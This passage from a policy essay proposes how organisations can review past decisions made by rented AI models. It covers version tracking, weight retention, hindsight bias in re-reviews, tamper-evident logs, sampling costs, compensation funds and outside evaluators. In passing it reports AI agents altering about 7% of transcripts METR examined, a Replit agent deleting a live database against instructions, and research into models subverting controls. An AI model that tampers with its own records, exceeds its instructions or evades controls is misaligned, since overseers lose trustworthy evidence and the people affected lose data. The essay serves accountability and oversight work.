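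Better records would have helped only partly. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine AI providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm which model is answering. Each answer comes back with a model name, but outsiders have to trust the provider that the name is accurate. Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because it controls randomness only within one version, and the provider can still change the version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, served ten successive releases under the single name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months.

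Hosting companies change models too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. Almost all were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked two of the hosts about the changes, and both said they could not share details.

Abraham and Bucknall point to a better system already in use at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each model version by a code calculated from its contents. Any change to the contents produces a new code, and customers can still use the old versions.

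### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on old models and the possible welfare of the models. Keeping the weights would also help with lookbacks, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

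Storage is a small part of the cost. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Most of the cost comes from running old models for customers, so the promise does not include access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use that model after its retirement in January 2026, but does not commit to doing the same for every future model.

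The promise also covers only the weights, not old system prompts, safety filters or serving software, and the bug that produced Thai characters shows why those matter. An experimental model with little internal use may not qualify. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the commitment would end just when its customers could no longer rely on the company for help.

Another objection is safety. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, keeping it could be reckless, because a thief might steal the weights or the model might copy itself elsewhere. This creates a conflict for a lookback, since investigators may most need to run the model that everyone else wants to destroy. OpenAI encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which preserved it but left the people investigating unable to use it. For most faults, including a bias against informal English,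 the danger is small and deletion would be hard to justify. For a dangerous model, the developer could keep an encrypted copy offline and let investigators run it only on isolated machines.

### What a deployer can do without the weights

For each run, an agency that rents its model can still save the full prompt, the settings, the seed if the provider allows one, every document and tool result, and the model name the provider returned. It can also request a dated version of the model rather than a general name such as "deepseek-chat". A replay is then at least possible if the provider has kept the weights and agrees to help.

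The agency can also gather evidence while the model is still available. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers run a fixed set of tests on each update and block updates that fail. A deployer can't block a change that the provider makes without changing the model's name, but repeating the tests every week may reveal it. If the agency saves the answers, it also builds a dated record of how the model behaved.

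A retirement notice gives the agency a last chance to resample. Running a random 4,000 claims 20 times each would take 80,000 requests. Facchini made 194,400 requests in two days, so 60 days' notice is ample. But the notice can be shorter than the provider's policy suggests. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 instead of its usual six, and Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The agency also can't answer every later question from stored runs. It could compare applicants who happened to write formally with those who wrote informally, but once the model is retired it could no longer rewrite a claim and see what the model would have done.

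Running the old claims on the provider's newer model is an unreliable way to find out what the old model did. In Facchini's tests, every model from all five providers favoured graduates of elite universities, so a successor might well reveal that a bias exists. But the bias can take a different form in the newer model. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the extra money was about €9,000. An investigator who used the newer model to work out how the old one had treated each founder would be wrong about many of them.

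An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines avoids most of these problems, because nobody else can change or retire its copy.

### What a second reading can prove

A person can decide an old case again without using a model, but that person can also be wrong. Ireland's review of old cervical screening slides shows how hard it is to interpret a second opinion.

The Irish government ordered the review in 2018, after it emerged that the national screening programme, CervicalCheck, had failed to tell many women with cancer about an earlier audit of their tests. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had experts read the slides again. According to the panel's testimony, published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2019), screeners at a Scottish hospital identified the slides they considered normal, and consultants from the English screening service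 also took part. The panel compared its readings of 1,659 slides with the original readings.

The magazine Cancerworld reports the results for the 1,038 women whose slides the panel reviewed with their consent or their families'. The panel disagreed with the original result for 308 women (30%). It judged that the original result had worsened the outcome for 159 (15%), about half of the 308. A different reading alone was not enough to show harm, because a missed abnormality might have made no difference to the woman's treatment.

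The slides that CervicalCheck had called normal produced more disagreement. According to a ministerial answer published by the Oireachtas (2019), the panel agreed that 55.1% of them were normal. It found minor abnormalities in almost 15% and serious ones in 30%.

Every woman in the review had developed cancer, and the programme had cleared far more women who never did. The review therefore does not show that the original screeners missed 45% of abnormal slides, or made a mistake on 45% of all normal ones. A reader who knew the purpose of the review also knew that each woman had developed cancer, which the original screener could not have known.

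This knowledge can change a reasonable person's reading. Suppose an ambiguous pattern of cells appears on 60% of slides from women with serious abnormalities and on 5% of other slides. In routine screening, where perhaps 2% of women have serious abnormalities, the chance that a slide with this pattern is one of theirs is:

(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 20%

A reviewer who knows that the woman later developed cancer might start from 50% instead of 2%, and the same calculation then gives about 92%. Both readers could be equally skilled and see the same cells. The reviewer may be right that the abnormality was there, but that does not show that a competent screener should have reported it at the time.

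This is hindsight bias, judging a past decision by what became known afterwards. How much it affected the Irish figures is unknown, because they don't measure how often the same experts would have found abnormalities in slides from healthy women. The review panel said that its results were in line with an English audit and "not in themselves a cause for concern", according to Medical Independent's *CervicalCheck discordant results ‘in line’ with English programme* (2019). In the English audit, reviewers agreed with 51% of the original normal readings. This is good evidence that Ireland was not unusually bad. But the English audit, like the Irish review, looked at women with cancer, so neither can show how many of the disagreements were avoidable mistakes.

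Some missed cases are unavoidable. HSE's *Expert Reference Group Interval Cancer Report CervicalCheck* estimates that screening will fail to prevent up to a third of diagnosed cancers, because of the limits of reading cells under a microscope.

Northern Ireland chose its slides differently, according to a report for its Department of Health (2026). Laboratories outside the health trust under review re-read slides from 17,425 women who had originally received normal results from the trust. An earlier report had concluded that this was impossible because there were too few screeners, but a change to a different first-stage test freed enough of them. Most women with a normal result never develop cervical cancer, so the screeners could infer little about a woman from her slide's inclusion in the review. They could still have been more suspicious than usual, because they were checking a service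 that was already in trouble.

### Judging old AI decisions blind

The agency's caseworkers face the same difficulty. They will probably find more mistakes than in ordinary work if they know that a biased model produced the refusals they are reviewing, but they may find fewer if they can read the model's fluent reasons for each refusal.

The agency should therefore hide the model's recommendation, its reasoning and the final decision from the reviewers. It should also mix in other claims, including some that the model approved and some that staff refused before the model was introduced. These control cases show how often the reviewers disagree with decisions that the fault could not have affected. If they overturn 18% of the model's refusals and 10% of the earlier staff refusals, only the difference of 8 percentage points can count as evidence against the model, and only if the two groups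 of claims are otherwise similar.

Reviewers also need some cases where the right answer is already known, such as claims that a tribunal settled after hearing full evidence. Suppose these show that the reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful refusals but also overturn 5% of correct ones. If 16,000 of the agency's 100,000 refusals were wrong, the reviewers would overturn 14,400 of those and 4,200 correct refusals, or 18,600 in total. The agency can work backwards from that total to the true rate:

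true rate = (overturned rate − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.186 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 16%

This corrects the estimate but does not identify the 4,200 people the agency would pay by mistake or the 1,600 it has missed. A second reviewer who doesn't see the first one's answer could reduce both numbers. She would help most in close cases, though two people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

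The evidence a reviewer sees should depend on the question she is answering. To judge whether the model made a reasonable recommendation, she should see only the documents the model had. To decide whether the agency owes the applicant money, she should also accept a payslip that turned up three years later. Someone can be entitled to a benefit even if nobody could have known it from her original claim, just as a woman can have an abnormality that no competent screener would have reported.

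The agency might prefer to use a newer AI model for some of this work, since it could re-read 100,000 refusals in days. However, the shared preference for elite graduates in Facchini's tests suggests that even a model from another company could have the same bias as the one under review. Human caseworkers may also think less of an applicant who writes informally. One solution is to have one person rewrite each claim in plain, standard English before the reviewer sees it, and another check that the facts are unchanged.

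## What to put in place before deployment

An agency can wait until it discovers a fault to hire reviewers, write to claimants and choose how to compensate them, but it has to record which model version refused a claim at the time of the refusal. The earlier reviews point to ten arrangements that an organisation should make before its AI system decides a real case.

| What to have in place | What happened without it |
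|---|---|
| A decision record for every case | Services Australia spent six months finding averaged debts because no field showed how it had calculated them |
| A link to the affected person and to later uses of the output | A prosecutor turned a cautious FBI hair report into a claim that the hair was Kevin Martin's, and the report alone could not show this |
| An exact version tag | Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced a model or only changed how it served it |
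| Retention for as long as harm can take to surface | Fujitsu's surviving archive begins in 2007, after many of the Horizon prosecutions |
| Tamper-evident storage that the AI system cannot reach | OpenAI's agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined |
| A preserved way to re-run decisions | OpenAI had locked away the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could test why it acted |
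| A written trigger for a lookback | A Post Office manager warned in 2010 that any review of Horizon would have to come out in court, and none began until 2012 |
| Presumptions for missing records | British lenders that lost all record of their dealer contracts may owe car buyers nothing |
| Direct notice to those affected | Only 15 of 402 defendants are known to have received the FBI task force's reports |
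| Money that survives insolvency | GMAC asked a bankruptcy court to treat its foreclosure review as an ordinary debt |

To see what these arrangements would cost, suppose a national benefits agency rents a language model and uses it for 10 million decisions over five years, or about 5,500 a day. The other figures are also assumptions:

- The agency refuses 2.5 million claims, and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $1,000 on average.
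- A short decision record takes up 2 kilobytes. A long agent transcript contains 3 million tokens and takes up 12 megabytes.
- Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month.
- A human reviewer spends an hour on each case, costs $50 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year.
- An AI search costs 10 cents per case.

### What to record

A two-kilobyte record can hold the claim number, a pseudonym for the claimant, the time, the model version and settings, the recommendation, the final decision, and the name of the caseworker who made it. The record should also include a method tag for each figure used in the decision, showing whether it came from a payslip, the claimant's own statement, or the model's estimate.

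Each time the agency passes a decision on, it should add the recipient and date to the record. Recipients might include a debt collector, another department, or a team that uses old decisions to train the next model. The training team is easy to forget, but the new model could reproduce the old model's fault even after the agency has switched the old one off.

Agent deployments require fuller records. Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each part of the software around the model, such as filters that can block an answer. They also recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after use, and how the agent got access, for example with a user's password or through an account the agent created. In a lookback, a list of every password and account the agent used would be a good place to start looking for outside victims.

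Ezell and colleagues mention that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the right log. The agency could similarly print a record number on every refusal letter. A claimant who complained four years later could then point a reviewer to the exact decision.

### Storage and retention

On the assumptions above, storage is cheap even for long transcripts:

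| | Short records | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million decisions | 20 gigabytes | 120 terabytes |
| Monthly cost of the full archive | $0.40 | $2,400 |
| Cost of keeping every record for ten years | $48 | $288,000 |

Three copies of the transcripts in separate places would cost $864,000, or about 9 cents per decision.

Poor logging can make storing transcripts far more expensive. Many agents resend their whole history to the model at every step. If a run has 300 steps and each adds 10,000 tokens, the finished transcript has 3 million tokens. But if the software saves every request in full, it stores 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 450 million tokens, which is 150 times as much. The archive would then cost about $360,000 a month. Saving each new piece of text once, with its position in the run, avoids this duplication.

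The retention period should start when the agency stops using a model version. If it starts at each decision, records of the earliest decisions are deleted first, even though the same version made the later ones. Ten years from a version's last use would match the usual time limit for product liability claims in Europe. It would not have covered some British car loans that were 18 years old when lenders had to account for them.

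To protect privacy, the agency could keep only the short records and a random 1% of the full records for ten years after the version's last use. It could delete the other full records when it deletes the claimants' ordinary case files. The 1% sample would contain 100,000 decisions, enough for researchers to try out tests developed later.

### A log that the system cannot rewrite

Tamper-evident logs usually rely on a hash, a short code calculated from a record in such a way that any change to the record produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

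hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the new record, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If someone alters record 4,000,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the 6 million that follow. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all of these hashes, so the agency should send the latest hash every night to an outsider, such as its regulator. With a common hash function, the hash is only 32 bytes, and it reveals nothing about any claimant.

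Checking one old record against a chain can require recalculating a long stretch of it. Many systems therefore arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it. A claimant's lawyer could then confirm that one record among 10 million is genuine with about 24 hashes, because each level of the tree doubles the number of records covered and 24 levels are enough for 10 million.

The log can hold the hashes while the records are stored elsewhere, so that the agency can delete a record without breaking the chain. The agency should add random text to each record before hashing it, and delete that text along with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess what a short record had contained and use the hash to check the guess.

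A hash cannot detect entries that were false when written, such as the transactions Fujitsu could insert under a sub-postmaster's name. The model, the caseworkers and the provider's engineers each need a separate digital signature, so that a reviewer can tell who wrote each entry. A hash also cannot detect events that nobody logged. To find these, the agency can compare a sample of its log with an independent record, such as the payments ledger or the network's record of outside connections.

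The AI system should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. The log should therefore be kept on separate machines, under an account whose password the system never has.

### Keeping the old system usable

The agency's contract should require the provider to keep the weights and serving software for as long as the agency keeps its records, and should specify who may use them in an investigation. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programmes, in which investigators work at the developer's premises or through a special connection with technical support.

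Backups of old versions may not work, so once a year the agency could ask the provider to test each one by re-running 100 stored decisions on it. If too few of the answers match the originals, both sides can look for the cause while the engineers who built the system are still available.

If the provider might go out of business, the agency could require the provider to deposit an encrypted copy of the model's weights with an independent custodian. Many providers would refuse because the weights are their most valuable asset. A large public buyer has some chance of getting this term, but a small clinic has almost none.

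### When to start

The agency needs separate triggers for stopping deletion and for starting a full review of cases, because stopping deletion is much cheaper. Keeping all 120 terabytes for another three months costs $7,200, so one credible report of a fault should be enough to stop deletion. A full review should require stronger evidence, such as finding the same fault in the agency's own 1% sample.

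Someone who did not buy or run the system should decide, in writing and within a fixed time such as 30 days, whether to review past cases. The Post Office left this decision to people who knew that a review could undermine their prosecutions.

Reports about other organisations' systems can also justify stopping deletion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents since 2022. In 92 of them a system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures had real consequences. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

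The agency could check the registry every month for its own model and tools. Finding no entries would not be reassuring, because the registry contains only what people have disclosed, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how often agents fail. They also exclude audits of biased output, so the registry would not include the test that exposed the benefits model.

Testing before deployment leaves a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. They found that every test involved an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted.

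### Finding the harmed cases

If people reviewed all 10 million cases, the work would take 10 million hours, or 5,000 people for a year, and cost $500 million. An AI search of every case would cost $1 million. If it flagged 100,000 cases for human review, those would take 50 people one year and cost another $5 million.

The price of 10 cents is plausible only for short claims. Long transcripts would need a cheap first filter. If that filter passed 1.9% of cases, as Anthropic's did, reading those transcripts at METR's cost of about $300 each would cost $57 million.

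The agency must then check the 9.9 million cases that the search did not flag. Reviewing a random 10,000 of them would cost $500,000, bringing the total for short claims to $6.5 million. If none of the 10,000 is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed harm is about 0.03%, by the same calculation as for a clean sample in the foreclosure review. The bound rises quickly if the reviewers find anything:

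| Harmful cases in the sample | Best estimate of missed cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 1,000 | about 4,700 |
| 5 | about 5,000 | about 10,400 |

Whether 3,000 missed cases is a good result depends on how many the search found. If reviewers confirm harm in 40,000 of the flagged cases, recall is at least 93% (40,000/43,000). If they confirm only 1,000, recall could be as low as 25% even with the same clean sample, and the agency should improve the search and run it again.

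These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every harmful case they review. If they recognise only 90%, the upper bound for a clean sample rises from about 3,000 to 3,300. If the fault is a bias that nobody can see in a single file, a clean sample provides almost no evidence that the bias is absent, and the agency would have to compare paired versions of claims instead.

Random sampling is also no use for very rare harm. If one decision in a million is harmful, the agency has made ten harmful decisions, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it must review a share f of all decisions such that:

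(1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 26%

That is 2.6 million cases and $130 million, and on average the reviewers would find two or three of the ten.

Rare and serious harm often leaves traces, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account or a connection to an outside address, and a computer can search every case for these traces. The agency can test this search by planting disguised examples of the harm among the real records. If the search finds all 59 planted examples, the agency can be 95% confident that the search would find at least 95% of similar ones, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The test does not show whether the search would find kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

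### Missing records and notice

If the agency lost the records of 2% of its refusals, or 50,000 claims, and had to presume that all of those refusals were wrong, it would pay $50 million. That is more than 170 times the cost of storing one copy of every transcript for ten years. This rule would give the agency a strong incentive to keep records, but most of the money could go to people who lost nothing. If 40,000 of the 2.5 million refusals were wrong, only about 800 of the 50,000 people would have lost anything.

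A fairer rule would give each of the 50,000 claimants a fresh decision and accept the claimant's account unless the agency has evidence against it. The reviews would cost $2.5 million, almost nine times as much as storing the transcripts, so the agency would still have a financial reason to keep its records. It should have to pay without a fresh decision only if it destroyed the records after somebody had reported the fault. These rules should be set before deployment, when nobody yet knows who would gain from them.

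The agency should write directly to harmed claimants, because an intermediary may have reasons to stay silent, as did the prosecutors who received the FBI's reports. The letter should explain the fault, the result of the review and the amount owed. Where the agency has working bank details, it should pay without waiting for a reply. The register should show whether each letter was returned undelivered and each payment arrived, so that staff can keep looking for people who have moved.

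### Money that will still be there

If the review confirms 40,000 wrongful refusals, compensation costs $40 million and the whole lookback costs $46.5 million, or $4.65 for each of the 10 million decisions. Nobody knows the total cost before deployment. If 4% of all decisions were harmful, as in the smaller benefits example, compensation alone would cost $400 million.

Setting aside the expected cost of a fault does not work for a single agency. An agency that estimates a 10% chance of a $46.5 million fault would save $4.65 million, which is far too little if the fault occurs and unnecessary if it does not. If 100 similar agencies each paid $4.65 million into a shared fund, it would hold $465 million, enough for the ten faults they should expect.

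That calculation assumes the faults are independent. If all 100 agencies rent the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all have the fault at once and need $4.65 billion, ten times what the fund holds. An insurer would face the same problem. A shared fund therefore needs a cap on how many members depend on one model, or a government guarantee.

Where the money is held matters as much as the amount. If a company keeps the reserve in its own accounts and then fails, harmed people have to compete with other creditors for it. If creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar, a harmed person owed $1,000 would get $200. A trust generally protects the money from other creditors, but the rules vary by country. A court may also reverse a payment made shortly before bankruptcy, so it is safer to pay into the trust from the first decision. Another option is a bank guarantee, which the bank must honour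 even if the company cannot pay.

A government agency is unlikely to go bankrupt, but its provider might, and a liquidator has little reason to pay to keep the provider's old models and records usable. The trust should therefore also cover that cost.

### Who selects, pays, sets the scope and publishes

An organisation can influence a review by choosing the reviewers, paying them, deciding what they may examine, or controlling what they publish. The American foreclosure servicers proposed and paid their own consultants, and OpenAI limited the scope of METR's investigation.

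The benefits agency could settle all four questions in advance. The regulator would choose the reviewer from a list of qualified organisations. The agency would pay the fee into a separate account before the work began, and the amount would not depend on the findings. The review would cover everyone the fault might have harmed, and the reviewer could widen its scope. The reviewer would control the report, and an outside lawyer would decide any dispute over redactions.

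The regulator may not be independent enough either, especially if it approved the system or belongs to the same government. The FBI's second hair review suggests a partial answer, which is to give representatives of the people affected a say in the standards and let them check the results.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reviewers who arrive after an incident need time to learn where the records are. Some AI companies have begun giving outside assessors access before an incident occurs. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and stands to gain from such access, but its point about timing is sound.

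Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access in October. It explains that evaluators can see information too sensitive to publish, then share reasoned conclusions about it, and adds that they should not own shares in the company. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff.

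OpenAI named four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms differ between them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own in detail. They are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member |
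| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses free model credits | OpenAI pays no fee, but covers computing costs |
| Who sets the scope | METR has broad access, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can report refusals |
| Who may publish | METR, with redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | Transluce, with redactions of non-public information and nothing on internal-only models |

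Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps keep careless remarks out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true account that no records support. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

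METR's part of the OpenAI programme comes closest to a lookback. METR will sample records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the pilots but argues they do not meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had offered.

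Even when an outside reviewer has broad access, the public may have little evidence to check. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

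Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

That argument is weaker for a lookback. Outsiders need to know how many records the reviewers searched, how they tested the search, how many harmed people they found and how many of those people received a remedy. A competitor would learn little from this information about building a better model. The names of harmed people should stay private, but a regulator could check them.

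Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but those terms do not resolve the last objection. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away because their powers come from law.

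The concern about staffing also seems fair. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the research assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 1,100 hours, enough to review about 1% of the 100,000 flagged cases in the benefits example. An assessment team this size could check the method and some of the results, but the agency would need other people to do most of the review.

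METR's funding offers some protection because it comes mainly from donations, and METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it still depends on those companies for access.

### Objections

The most common objection is likely to be cost. If four people run the log and the yearly tests for $100,000 a year each, they cost $2 million over five years. Including storage for three copies of every transcript, the total is about 29 cents per decision, excluding the compensation fund. This is small compared with an average loss of $1,000, but the cost per decision depends on scale. A clinic that hired the same number of people and made 10,000 decisions over the same five years would pay $200 per decision.

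The privacy objection is harder to answer. Even the short records reveal who applied for benefits and who was refused, and the agency would hold them for ten years or more. It should keep them apart from its everyday systems and open them only for a lookback or an authorised test. A review should also never leave a claimant worse off. Otherwise, claimants might reasonably fear that the agency would use the archive to find new debts. Massachusetts applied a similar rule when it barred harsher sentences for defendants who reopened their cases.

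An organisation's lawyers may rightly object that every record it keeps could become evidence against it. If the rules favour organisations that have lost their records, it is rational to delete them early. The presumptions above are meant to reverse that incentive. Records can also protect the organisation. In the worked example, they would let the agency defend almost 2.5 million correct refusals. Without them, it might have to decide all those cases again.

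Regulators could help by reducing fines for organisations that find and report their own faults. They should not reduce compensation, since the claimant's loss is the same however the fault was discovered.

Some harm cannot be remedied. The FBI task force reviewed Benjamin Boyle's case two years after his execution, and no refund could help the people who died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. When a decision could cause irreversible harm, the money is better spent on reviewing it before it takes effect. If one benefit decision in 1,000 could cause such harm, for example by stopping payments to someone who depends on them for medical care, there would be 10,000 of these decisions over five years. An hour of human review for each would cost $500,000, the same as checking the sample of unflagged cases afterwards. An agent should also have to wait for approval before deleting data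 or sending it outside the organisation.

Irreversible decisions are hard to identify. An ordinary refusal may lead to one claimant's eviction and barely affect another, and the file may not show the difference. If claimants could appeal quickly and keep receiving payments in the meantime, the agency would catch some of the cases it failed to predict.

### What only a provider can do

A small deployer can afford most of the record keeping, but some parts of a lookback depend on the provider:

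| | Small deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Short records, full prompts and answers, in a separate account that the AI system cannot edit | Changes to the model and serving software, and a list of customers who used each version |
| Re-running | Request a dated version and save test answers | Keep the weights and serving software usable |
| Search | Decide its own cases again | Look for rare faults across many customers |
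| Notice | Write to the people affected | Warn every deployer that used the faulty version |
| Money | Buy insurance or join a shared fund | Fund claims that may come from many deployers at once |

Suppose 1,000 small deployers make 10,000 decisions each, instead of one national agency making all 10 million, and one decision in 10,000 is harmful. Each deployer will have one harmful case on average, and about 37% will have none. A clinic that notices its single case will probably correct it and move on, just as Post Office staff corrected 108 duplicate cash transfers without realising they had a common cause. Together, the deployers will have about 1,000 cases, which should be enough to reveal a pattern.

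The provider can see that pattern only if it has the records or its customers report errors. Under a zero-retention agreement it has no records, so reporting is essential. A report could contain the model version, the type of task and a description of the error, without personal details. The provider should also have to pass on warnings quickly, since a deployer that keeps logs for 30 days loses a day of evidence for each day the provider waits.

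A small buyer cannot negotiate all of this alone. Hospitals or councils could buy together and insist on the same terms, or the law could require every provider to offer them. A clinic that cannot get such terms could run an open-weight model on its own machines, if it has the skills to do so safely. Otherwise, it should use a provider's model only for decisions that its staff could make again from the clinic's own files.
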